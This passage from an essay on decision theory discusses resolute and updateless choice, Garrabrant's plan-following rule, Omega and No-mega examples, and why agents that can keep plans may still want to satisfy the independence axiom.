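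This doesn't show that reason requires separability. Another commenter noted that a hitchhiker who looks only at future consequences would, if given the chance, choose to become someone who keeps commitments. Jaffray is also less pessimistic than the standard game-theoretic view, on which each self does what it likes best. He points out that successive selves share many interests and can't hide their intentions from one another, which should make cooperation easier than between strangers.

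An agent that can keep to a plan may not have one. A critic of resolute choice in the same discussion complained that it needs a special time at which the agent fixes its strategy. The first node of a decision tree would serve, but no such point is marked in a life. (The critic thought sophisticated choice was even worse, because it needs a definite last choice to work back from.) When something comes up that the plan didn't cover, a merely resolute agent chooses afresh. If an exploiter's scheme is already under way by then, the agent may lose money that a plan would have saved.

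### How far back to go

Garrabrant proposes following the plan you would have made if you had thought about it in advance. His couple use this rule to settle on Atlanta after the offer disappears overnight. The rule covers events the couple did not foresee, but they have to decide which earlier moment to imagine themselves in.

Suppose that before the couple heard of any vacancy in California, they had thought a vacancy only 10% likely. At that time they would have planned to go to Boston in every case in which they don't go to California. Once Bob had an 80% chance of the job, they would have chosen Atlanta as the fallback, which conflicts with the earlier plan. A fully updateless couple uses the earliest prior it can, but then its choice depends on probabilities it may have had little basis for.

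This dependence can leave the agent worse off. An updateless agent's prior determines how much each observation can change what it does, and no later evidence can revise this. In one example, Omega rewards people who would pay, and No-mega rewards people who would refuse Omega. An agent starts 60% confident that Omega will visit it every day with a fresh coin and 40% confident that No-mega will come instead. No-mega would base each day's reward on what the agent would have done if Omega had come that day.

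By the agent's prior, a policy of refusing is worth 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,000 a day and a policy of paying is worth 0.6 × $4,950 = $2,970, so the agent refuses. Omega then visits every day for a thousand days. The agent knows that its visitor is Omega but still refuses every time, because it continues to weight No-mega's world by its prior. An agent that updated after the first visit and made a new plan for the remaining ones would pay, and would gain about $4.9 million on average.

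If 40% was a reasonable estimate, the updateless agent has lost a good bet, but if there was never any reason to believe in No-mega, it has made a mistake that nothing it sees can correct. Updateless agents can also fail to reach agreements that would benefit them both. Suppose two of them must divide $100 and get nothing if their demands add up to more. Each began by thinking that most others would back down, so it adopted a policy of demanding $60 whatever it learns about the other. When they meet, each can see that the other won't yield, but both still demand $60 and get nothing.

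An agent could protect itself by occasionally updating its probabilities and making a new plan. But a couple like Alice and Bob would then go back to paying the fee to keep Atlanta. A couple that added their expectations could make a new plan every morning without losing anything, as long as no predictor is involved, because the rest of their old plan would still be the best one by their updated probabilities.

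That is a reason to satisfy independence even for an agent that could keep to a plan, and it is stronger the less the agent trusts its first prior. A weaker version applies to the other two axioms whose money pumps depend on separability. To avoid those pumps, the agent with the egg has to remember what it has refused, and the dean's candidate has to remember what he decided. Someone with complete and transitive preferences could forget the whole morning and still keep his $20.
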